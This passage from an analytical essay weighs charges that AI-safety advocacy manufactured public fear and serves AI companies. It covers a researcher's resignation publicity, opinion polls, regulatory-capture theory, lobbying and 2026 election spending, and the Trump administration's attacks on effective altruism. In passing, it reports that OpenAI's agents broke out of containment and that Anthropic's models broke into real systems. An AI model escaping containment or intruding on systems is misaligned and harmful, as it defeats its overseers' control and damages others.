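The evidence about how Coxon made his announcement is much stronger. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before he posted his thread from an account less than a week old with no followers. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that three advocates reposted the thread within 15 minutes: Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. The fourteenth person to repost it worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving.

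The next day the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he replied, "Not at all." Two weeks later Pirate Wires, a technology publication generally hostile to the movement, reported that a communications firm called DEY. had been helping him with media appearances. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says that Pirate Wires relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him an interview for 9 September. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately answered its questions. Smith's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState, reported further details, including a group chat of about ten people and a similar denial to The Washington Post.

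*The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, in the Hindustan Times, carries the account Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal. He said he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI-safety community, who quickly amplified him. This is plausible and explains the early reposts. However, it doesn't fit well with his answer to Baier, "Not at all". Perhaps he thought Baier was asking whether somebody had put him up to it, but a viewer would have taken the answer to mean that he had no help.

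A fact supports one explanation over another only if the fact is more likely when the first is true. By this test, the facts about Coxon support rather different conclusions.

| Fact | Good evidence that | Weak evidence that |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper interview came out before the thread | Somebody briefed a reporter in advance | Anyone other than Coxon arranged it |
| Three advocates reposted an unknown account within 15 minutes | They knew about the thread beforehand | They influenced his decision to resign |
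| A communications firm sought interviews for him | He had professional help with publicity by 9 September | The firm shaped what he believed |
| He told Baier he had worked with no third parties | He misled viewers about his help | His warning about AI is false |

The choice of firm doesn't reveal much about who was behind him, because DEY. has worked for both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who traces the movement's ideas to eugenics.

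Critics also point to money. Coxon reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who wants AGI built, concludes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the companies to change them from inside and then chose his moment. Goertzel admits that the exact size of the scholarship is now hard to verify, and he thinks Coxon's fears are sincere.

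Coxon's scholarship and his reading of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a teenager are decent evidence that he worried about AI before he worked on it. But the infiltration theory doesn't explain the next three years very well. He worked on pretraining, the stage that gives models most of their abilities, and continued after a friend argued that this was dangerous. A former colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher". He moved to safety research only a week before he resigned, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

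He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People seldom give up money to take part in a marketing campaign, so this is fairly good evidence that he was sincere. It isn't conclusive, since he hopes to go into public communication about AI, where fame is valuable.

amuse on X's *Follow the Power* makes the fullest case about the organisations that amplified him. A fund associated with Tallinn recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025, and Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Its strongest point is that the public heard Coxon through an existing network of advocates. That is true of the first half-hour, but three reposts can't account for more than 100 million views. Hubinger's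 agreement, the incidents of the summer, and Anthropic's disclosure the same week that its own models had broken into real systems again probably did far more. So did the claim itself, which is that the people building a product think it may kill you.

The critics can be overcounted too, because they share sources. Townhall, Goertzel and *Follow the Power* all rely on Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates donors, for key facts about the reposts or the scholarship. Schachtel is a source both for the charge against Humans First and for the claim that Coxon spent less than two months at Anthropic. Someone who reads six articles about the network may have read the work of only two or three investigators. Sharing sources doesn't make the critics a conspiracy, and the same reasoning seems to apply to advocates who read and repost each other.

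Coxon's launch fails the legitimate-persuasion tests of disclosure and of truthfulness about the help he received, but it easily passes the test of giving others an open chance to answer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, and Trump rejected the warnings within days. paddo (2026) observed in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed and then published a plan to keep building. The consumer group Public Citizen, which is not part of the effective altruist network, used the resignation to press its own complaints about the companies in *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*.

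### What the polls measure

The charge of manufactured consent would be weaker if the public was already worried before these campaigns. Polls can help show whether it was, although pollsters have asked very different questions and had different funders. The table compares a 2026 Politico poll, reported by Forlini, with earlier polls by Monmouth University, the Pew Research Center, Gallup, Rethink Priorities and the AI Policy Institute. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, and Tallinn's fund recommended $1.6 million for it in 2025.

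| Poll | Who paid | What Americans said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, 2015 and 2023 | The university | Worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44%, then 55% |
| Pew, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 | Mainly the Pew Charitable Trusts | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37%, 38%, 52%, 50% |
| Gallup, 2023 and 2024 | Bentley University, with Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40%, then 31% |
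| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | The institute | Would rather slow AI development down than speed it up | 72% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | A nonprofit with EA donors | AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years | 9% |
| Gallup, 2025 | A group founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
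| Politico, 2026 | Politico | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |

The results don't consistently match the sponsors' interests. The lowest figure comes from a nonprofit that effective altruists help to fund, and the highest from a group mainly concerned with American competitiveness with China. A result that a sponsor might not have wanted deserves a little more trust, so the support for safety rules is probably real. But people who support slower development in general may feel differently if a question mentions what they would have to give up.

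Poll results depend heavily on wording. The gap between Politico's 63% and Rethink Priorities' 9% partly reflects the three eventful years between the polls, but it also reflects the difference between asking whether something is a risk and asking whether it is likely to happen soon. A homeowner might call a house fire a moderate risk without expecting one this decade. In the same 2023 study, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so most of those who agreed evidently thought extinction unlikely in the near future. Campaigners who quote the higher figure and critics who quote the lower one can therefore both be accurate.

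Forlini says hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism. That may be true, but a single poll can't show growth. Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay also appeared in the same few weeks, so they may have contributed to any increase.

People can also be concerned about AI without making it a priority. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and through 2025 hardly anybody answered AI. People will tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity and then vote on prices and immigration. A shallow majority like this gives politicians permission to act but puts little pressure on them to do so, and it leaves small, organised groups a lot of room to decide what the action should be. This is the situation Olson's logic describes, and it favours the AI companies' lobbyists as much as the safety movement's.

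### Whether the concern came first

In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 44% of Americans already worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy had not yet made its grant to OpenAI, Horizon didn't exist, and donors were spending hardly any money on persuading the public. The movement's ideas had some influence on this opinion, since Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had recently issued well-publicised warnings and Bostrom's book was a bestseller, but Americans had also been watching films about murderous computers for half a century.

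Pew's series shows that concern jumped between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Unfortunately for anyone trying to find the cause, ChatGPT spread, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, and Hinton left Google in those same months. What happened afterwards is more informative. The movement's funding for policy and advocacy kept growing, but Pew's figure stayed at around half until 2025, and the share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% in a year. If money could simply buy alarm, those numbers should have risen. (They might have fallen further without the campaigns, since the companies were advertising too.)

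Experiments can isolate the effect of a message from other events. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried them much more throughout.

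This result counts against Sacks and some of the movement's critics on the left. If people distrust AI mainly because donors have frightened them with extinction, as Sacks argues, he would have to explain why present harms came out on top. AI-ethics researchers have long feared that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination and surveillance. That apparently doesn't happen among ordinary readers, but it could still happen among officials or journalists, who have limited time and must choose what to work on.

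But the experiments also show that warnings raise people's concern, at least when they are questioned within minutes of reading a headline. Nobody has measured the effect of years of such headlines. The movement's campaigns have probably made Americans somewhat more afraid of an AI catastrophe, as the campaigners intended.

The evidence fits Lippmann's account of Mark Antony, who attached his own programme to a feeling the crowd already had, better than it fits the idea of a plot. Most Americans were uneasy about AI before the campaigns of 2026 began. That unease could equally have led to demands for job protection, stricter rules on chatbots or a halt to new data centres. No poll in the table asked people to choose between those measures and an international effort to pace automated AI research.

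## The charge that safety serves the AI companies

Public unease about AI could lead to many different laws, some much better for AI companies than others. A halt to new data centres would hurt every company, while a licensing scheme for AI models might hurt a start-up far more than it would hurt Google. Some critics therefore think that a commercial elite is behind AI safety. They argue that warnings of catastrophe lead to strict rules, which protect the companies already in front.

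This would be regulatory capture much as Stigler described it, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should oversee. The researchers who issue the warnings could help bring it about even if they are sincere.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The usual account of how this could happen without a plot comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 Yandle joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to have to teach the regulators some economics. Many already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

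He explained this with the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported them because they had no legal competition on Sundays. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. The Baptists made the laws respectable, and both groups could gain without meeting.

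This story doesn't show that the laws were bad. If Sunday drinking did harm, they may have reduced it even though criminals profited. But the bootleggers' support depended on the details. Baptists would presumably have preferred a law that also put the bootleggers in prison, which the bootleggers would not have supported. The AI equivalent of the law they did support would keep newcomers out and let the leading companies go on building the most dangerous models. Somebody who fears extinction has no reason to want such a law, so the details of a bill are some evidence of whose interests shaped it.

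The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory to AI, with safety advocates, many of whom it considers "undoubtedly sincere", as the Baptists. It argues that because lawmakers know little about a new technology, advocates can teach them to see it mainly as a source of harm, and company lobbyists and experts then bend the resulting rules to suit themselves. It also suggests that AI companies might well want the state's protection because they face heavy competition. The lead in AI has passed between five or six companies, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

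### A fixed cost on two firms

The mechanism depends on costs that don't grow with a company's size. Imagine a law that makes every AI developer employ a safety team, pay outside auditors and file reports, at a cost of $5 million a year. Suppose two firms each keep 20% of their revenue as profit.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $4 million |
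| Cost of complying | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 25% |
| Result after the law | Profit of $1.995 billion | Loss of $1 million |

The small firm has to close or sell itself, but the large firm has to pay the $5 million too. If the large firm picks up half of the small firm's customers, it earns another $10 million in revenue and $2 million in profit, so the law still costs it $3 million. It gains only if the law removes at least three such rivals, and if the law removes ten, it gains $15 million.

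A fixed cost doesn't by itself show that a large company benefits. The capture argument is stronger where the company has many small rivals, or where many people are about to start competing firms, and weaker where its main rivals are so large that $5 million would matter little to them.

Legislators can also reverse the effect with a threshold. If the law exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue, the small firm pays nothing, while the large one pays $5 million and gains no advantage from it. A firm that just crosses the threshold pays 1% of its revenue, which is a nuisance but not much of a barrier.

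Yandle warned that rules of this kind are hard to get rid of, because the groups that benefit made political sacrifices to get them and will fight to keep them. Someone who worries about capture therefore has a good reason to object before a law passes.

### What the research shows

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, meaning that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf describes the harms that would follow and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules, Metcalf notes, and few authors have said much about the danger of capture. The paper warns about what could happen, so it can't settle whether any company has already captured safety regulation.

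Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. They spoke with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company building general-purpose AI. They showed each person a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

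| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials discuss, and in what terms | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers, or promoting those who already agree | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
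| Media capture | Influencing journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money for campaigns, favours for officials | 4 |

The interviews go against the bootlegger story in one important respect. Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three raised the possibility that companies would use AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because anybody who can afford the training can also afford to comply with the rules. The other said that AI companies weren't trying to shut out rivals through regulation, since they had yet to sell their products successfully.

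That second reason is now out of date. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) mentions a report that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. A company with that much revenue to protect has more reason to keep competitors out than any AI company had in early 2024.

Another interviewee described a subtler motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it needn't spend more and its competitors have to match it. This could happen even with a threshold, because those competitors are also large.

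Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that point. RAND's ethics committee approved the study, and RAND had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy the year before. By the standard critics apply to other research, these ties are a reason to be a little careful with the study's finding that companies mostly want weaker rules.

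Researchers with no sympathy for the AI-safety movement have also reached a similar finding. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, read 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances of the 27 mechanisms of capture they were looking for. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires companies to be free of it. Companies that wanted strict rules would be unlikely to make these arguments. The researchers say that their study is descriptive and doesn't measure how much capture occurs, and people who set out to catalogue corporate interference will find some. But they could have found companies calling for heavy regulation, and they mostly found companies opposing it.

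Companies can also use safety to avoid rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that technical methods companies present as protecting people can help a company place its handling of data outside the scope of existing law. One example is federated learning, which trains a model on many users' devices without gathering their data in one place. On this view, a company would talk about safety to persuade officials that a law is unnecessary. Critics who accept this argument and critics who accept the bootlegger story agree that safety serves the companies, but they expect companies to lobby in opposite directions.

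### David Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known version of the bootlegger charge came from David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

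A week later, Amodei responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) by describing SB 53, the California law that Sacks's allies disliked most. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

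The exemption is a strong reply because anyone can check it and it removes the mechanism the charge depends on. The point about customers is weaker, because a company can be glad to have start-ups as customers and still not want any of them to become rivals.

Sacks's claim about the "state regulatory frenzy" also looks exaggerated. The R Street Institute, which shares his dislike of these laws, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures within a year. Legislators had many reasons to introduce them, including concern about lost jobs, and one company probably prompted no more than a small fraction.

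The charge would be stronger if it were about large competitors rather than start-ups. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring its large competitors to publish theirs would cost Anthropic very little and cost them slightly more. The interviewee described this motive to Wei and colleagues, and it may well have played some part. But publishing a document is cheap for a company the size of Google, and if the documents are useful, the public gains as well.

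Kahn describes an argument in August 2026 in which Sacks repeated the accusation. Gavin Baker, an investor, had said on a podcast that people he trusted told him Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's claim is hearsay and deserves little weight unless one of those people comes forward. Sacks argued that a regulator for AI would be like the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait for approval while China's did not. He said that Amodei thinks advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

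Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt small companies, companies that spend little on training, or models that aren't at the cutting edge. He added that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models take so much computation to train and run.

Sacks has a better argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, than about the revenue threshold. If a law made developers responsible for whatever people did with a model after its release, a company that keeps its model on its own servers could comply by monitoring how customers use it, but a company that gives its model away could not. Start-ups that build on free models would lose them, even if the law exempted the start-ups themselves. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" and also address their particular risks. Whether a law can do both depends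 on how legislators write it, so it seems reasonable to scrutinize Anthropic on this point.

Kahn defends regulation by comparing AI to restaurants. Big chains probably find it easier to comply with food-safety rules than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. So a rule can favour large firms somewhat and still be worth having. The comparison is weaker for AI, because opening a restaurant is cheap, while only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, whatever the rules.

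The critics also disagree about whether fear of AI helps or hurts AI companies. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions a long-standing accusation of "doom marketing", meaning that Anthropic advertises its products by calling them dangerously good. Baker, by contrast, complains that Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI, helped to stir up opposition to data centres, and made it harder for AI companies to do business. Both effects could be real. But Anthropic needs data centres too, so if Baker is right, frightening people to win a regulatory advantage would also hurt Anthropic's own business.

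The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* says it is only fair to be sceptical of someone who asks for aggressive regulation with so much money at stake in AI. That scepticism is fair and applies equally to investors who ask for no regulation, including Baker and Sacks.

### How the companies lobbied

Wei and colleagues report that AI companies that publicly support regulation are often much less supportive in private, so their lobbying on particular bills is better evidence of what they want.

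If AI companies were using fear of catastrophe to shut out rivals, they should have welcomed California's SB 1047, which focused on disasters and applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was "essential", and within fifteen months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. That timing matches OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, sent in August 2024.

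Someone who believes the charge could answer that the companies want only rules they wrote themselves. That may be true, but then the AI-safety movement wasn't serving them when it supported SB 1047 against most of the industry.

The governor vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Thresholds are the best answer to the complaint about start-ups, but they leave gaps in protection, so a legislator who fears both capture and catastrophe has to trade one risk against the other.

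The pattern was similar with SB 53 the following year. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the law openly, and OpenAI reportedly tried to pressure the law's supporters with legal threats, according to The Decoder.

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies trying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. The companies pressed for a broad exemption for open-source models and for a higher threshold of computing power, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Cédric O, a former French minister known for criticising the technology industry, joined the French start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. In 2023, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings about AI were with industry. In Washington that year, industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI.

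Mistral's case suggests that small firms are not simply victims of regulation. A young company can lobby as hard as an old one, and an exemption for start-ups can also protect a well-funded company that is building dangerous models. It is hard to see how the European rules could have been the companies' own idea when companies fought them in this way.

### Money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 AI companies and their investors were paying for both sides of the argument. The Stanford Review says that Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a nonprofit that backs AI regulation, and that Public First supplies most of the money for the Jobs and Democracy PAC. On the other side, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, support Leading the Future. It began with more than $100 million and backs candidates who want a single national framework for AI to replace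 the state laws that Sacks complains about.

Anthropic's funding of Public First is probably the best evidence for the bootlegger charge, because the company is spending money to get its own industry regulated. But a company whose leaders sincerely feared AI would also spend money to get rules, as Baptists did.

Leading the Future helps to tell the explanations apart. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so its opposition is what the bootlegger story predicts. The story doesn't explain why Brockman, OpenAI's president, was paying to prevent strict rules that would supposedly protect incumbents like OpenAI. He then withdrew a further $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Altman endorsed Amodei's essay on slowing down the same month, so OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds or disagreed with each other.

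Candidates backed by the industry did badly in close races. A fund in Leading the Future's network spent more than $2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost with 46.5% of the vote. It also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates, in North Carolina and Montana, who both lost. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against the Montana candidate, so AI's critics may have outspent the industry in that race. Guardrails Alliance also spent at least $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, who lost too. Leading the Future spent most of its money on candidates who were already likely to win, and dozens of them did.

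Most of the Republicans whom AI political funds supported lost, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but that is too strong, because Republicans lost nearly everywhere. The president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Elon Musk, who gave more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $166 million, also had little success, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

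Exit polls found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Those voters were prompted with the issue, and the question mixed fear of AI with annoyance about data centres. Gallup's open question finds far less concern. Even so, it is hard to argue after November that ordinary voters don't care.

The money may have had an effect even where it failed to win elections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, thinks Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of supporting AI regulation. Threats of this kind work even on politicians who never face the advertisements. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the threat had become less useful by the autumn, when the industry's funds changed tactics after a backlash from both parties.

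### The slowdown as a cartel

Apart from any effect of compliance costs, a slowdown could help the leading companies by reducing competition among them. Each spends billions on training because it is afraid of falling behind the others. An agreement to slow down together could let each keep its place and save money while customers waited longer for better products, and competition law is meant to prevent such agreements.

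In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on this theory, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The leaders had endorsed Amodei's essay within hours of each other. But American courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt other firms. The suit looks much stronger if the companies secretly agreed to hold back their models than if they only agreed in public that they should be required to do so.

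The commercial motive is hard to test because a sincere lab would also want its rivals to slow down at the same time. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and, days later, first suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world. It attached the conditions that its global peers agree and that somebody find a way to enforce the deal, so the offer required nothing of Anthropic until everybody else accepted. It was still an odd thing to tell future shareholders, who would be buying the company for its growth.

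OpenAI's pause is better evidence of sincerity because the company gave something up. After its agents broke out in July, it stopped part of its training for two weeks without any promise from its rivals, and Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI had just had a public accident, and any company might stop work after one, but members of a cartel don't usually stop production on their own.

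### A movement that depends on the companies

Some people inside the movement make the reverse accusation, that the companies have captured AI safety and the movement is too gentle with them as a result. Williams made this complaint about effective altruism in November 2026 and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

Some effective altruists describe the problem as a loop. Their movement decided that AI was one of the most important problems, and many of its members went to work at AI companies. Anthropic became so valuable that its staff grew rich. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and much of the money is likely to go to causes that effective altruists favour, including the organisations that test and criticise Anthropic's models.

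Nobody in this loop needs to be corrupt or to tell a researcher what to write. Donors give to work they think is good, and people who have spent years at Anthropic will probably think better of research that makes Anthropic safer than of campaigns to close it. After a few years of this, the research organisations have large staffs and the campaign groups are still tiny. People who make this argument compare it to drug companies paying for the research institutes that evaluate their drugs. That arrangement is a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute is in a poor position to announce that a drug doesn't work.

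This is Herman and Chomsky's third filter again, with AI companies in the government's place. It is also worse than Yandle's original story in one way, because the Baptists didn't live on the bootleggers' money, so a legislator could treat their opinion as independent.

Moskovitz, the movement's main funder, has a version of the same problem. He gave up the personal profit from his Anthropic stake when he gave it to his charity in 2025, but while the charity holds the shares, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

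Unusually, the people who describe the loop have said what would prove them right or wrong. If they are right, they expect to see the following by about 2031:

- Money from Anthropic shares makes up more than 40% of the funding of AI-safety nonprofits.
- Organisations that recommend binding limits on AI development grow more slowly than the rest.
- METR, which has a reputation for independence, grows more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds money from governments or from outside the industry.

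The critics would accept that they were wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the research led to binding limits on Anthropic.

One reply to this charge is that Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with each other, and some of them may give to its critics. Another is that governments are spending more on safety research and foundations outside effective altruism have begun to fund it. If that money grows fast enough, it could dilute the influence of Anthropic's staff. A third reply is that a donor who sells shares and gives away the cash does not give the recipient a financial interest in the company, though the donor's friends may still work there.

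People also cite METR and Redwood's long investigation of the July incident as proof that evaluators can embarrass a company. It is good evidence that they can embarrass OpenAI, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so a donor with Anthropic shares had no financial reason to mind. An equally damaging report on Anthropic, from an organisation that relies on donations from Anthropic employees, would be a much better test.

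The dispute has become personal. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a campaigner who was leaving the Effective Altruism Forum complained of having wasted time on people who were on the industry's "money and glory payroll". One reader replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, partly because of the campaigner's earlier posts. Another cited a survey in which only 5% of the forum's users wanted to speed AI up.

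The survey is a fair answer to the claim that effective altruists want an AI race. It doesn't answer the complaint about dependence, because a person can want AI to slow down and still take a salary from a company that is speeding it up. Many do, and they say that somebody careful should do the work. Others in the movement reply that the movement is too generous to the companies' policy staff and tends to treat them as public-minded advisers. In most industries, people would call such staff lobbyists and assume that they can't recommend anything their employer would hate.

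If Sacks is right, groups that Anthropic's wealth supports will push for strict rules, and if Williams is right, they will hold back. So far, Public First's campaigning fits Sacks's view better. But both could be right if the groups ask for rules that Anthropic can easily comply with, such as publishing safety protocols, and stay silent on rules that would stop it from training its next model.

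## The Trump administration's case against effective altruism

In September 2026, officials in the Trump administration began to say, much as some journalists and professors had, that an ideology had captured AI policy. Unlike journalists and professors, officials can act on that claim by canceling contracts, opening investigations and writing purchasing rules. They borrowed much of the argument from critics like Sacks, who had said since 2025 that a well-funded network was frightening people about AI.

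### From Hegseth's post to the memo

The administration's first attack on effective altruism came in February, in a dispute over military use of AI rather than over slowing AI down. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. His post accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", according to the copy on a forum for effective altruists in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026). He also called the company's outlook "defective altruism", according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*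 (2026). Later articles often quote the February post beside the September ones, which makes Hegseth look like part of the autumn campaign.

Effective altruism is a poor explanation of Anthropic's refusal, because someone unfamiliar with longtermism could have given the same reasons Amodei did. He said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

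The autumn campaign followed Amodei's essay of 12 September calling for a slower pace. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that two days later Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Pentagon's research office then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X over a picture of Trump saluting. Another of its posts read "No dooming."

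On 15 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". In another Fox appearance, which Mother Jones quotes at more length, he spoke of "death-cult-like philosophies" and predicted that the movement would spend more on lobbying. He had no doubt that it was running "a coordinated campaign to scare people" into decisions that would benefit some of the leading companies. Sacks repeated his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". By 17 September, Gold (2026) was reporting in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy.

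A week later, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo that had begun circulating in the White House. The memo says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and possible machine minds over Americans. It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the network's builders and calls their family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot". According to Singer, the memo's title describes it as an opposition research file.

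An unnamed political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote the memo, so AFP's report in the Khaleej Times is imprecise in calling it "a White House memo". The memo shows what somebody close to the president wanted him to think, but it doesn't show that he adopted that view.

Critics of the AI-safety movement objected when RAND privately gave Biden's staff drafts for the 2023 executive order. In this case, another outsider privately gave Trump's staff a memo with a line of attack, and the public doesn't know the author's name or who pays them. The author has disclosed less than RAND did, but the memo matters less because it is only a set of talking points, while RAND's drafts helped to shape legal requirements.

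### Contracts, letters and tax inspectors

The nearest thing to a legal penalty came in February and March, when the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage the government's systems, and ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that this was unlawful retaliation for criticising the government.

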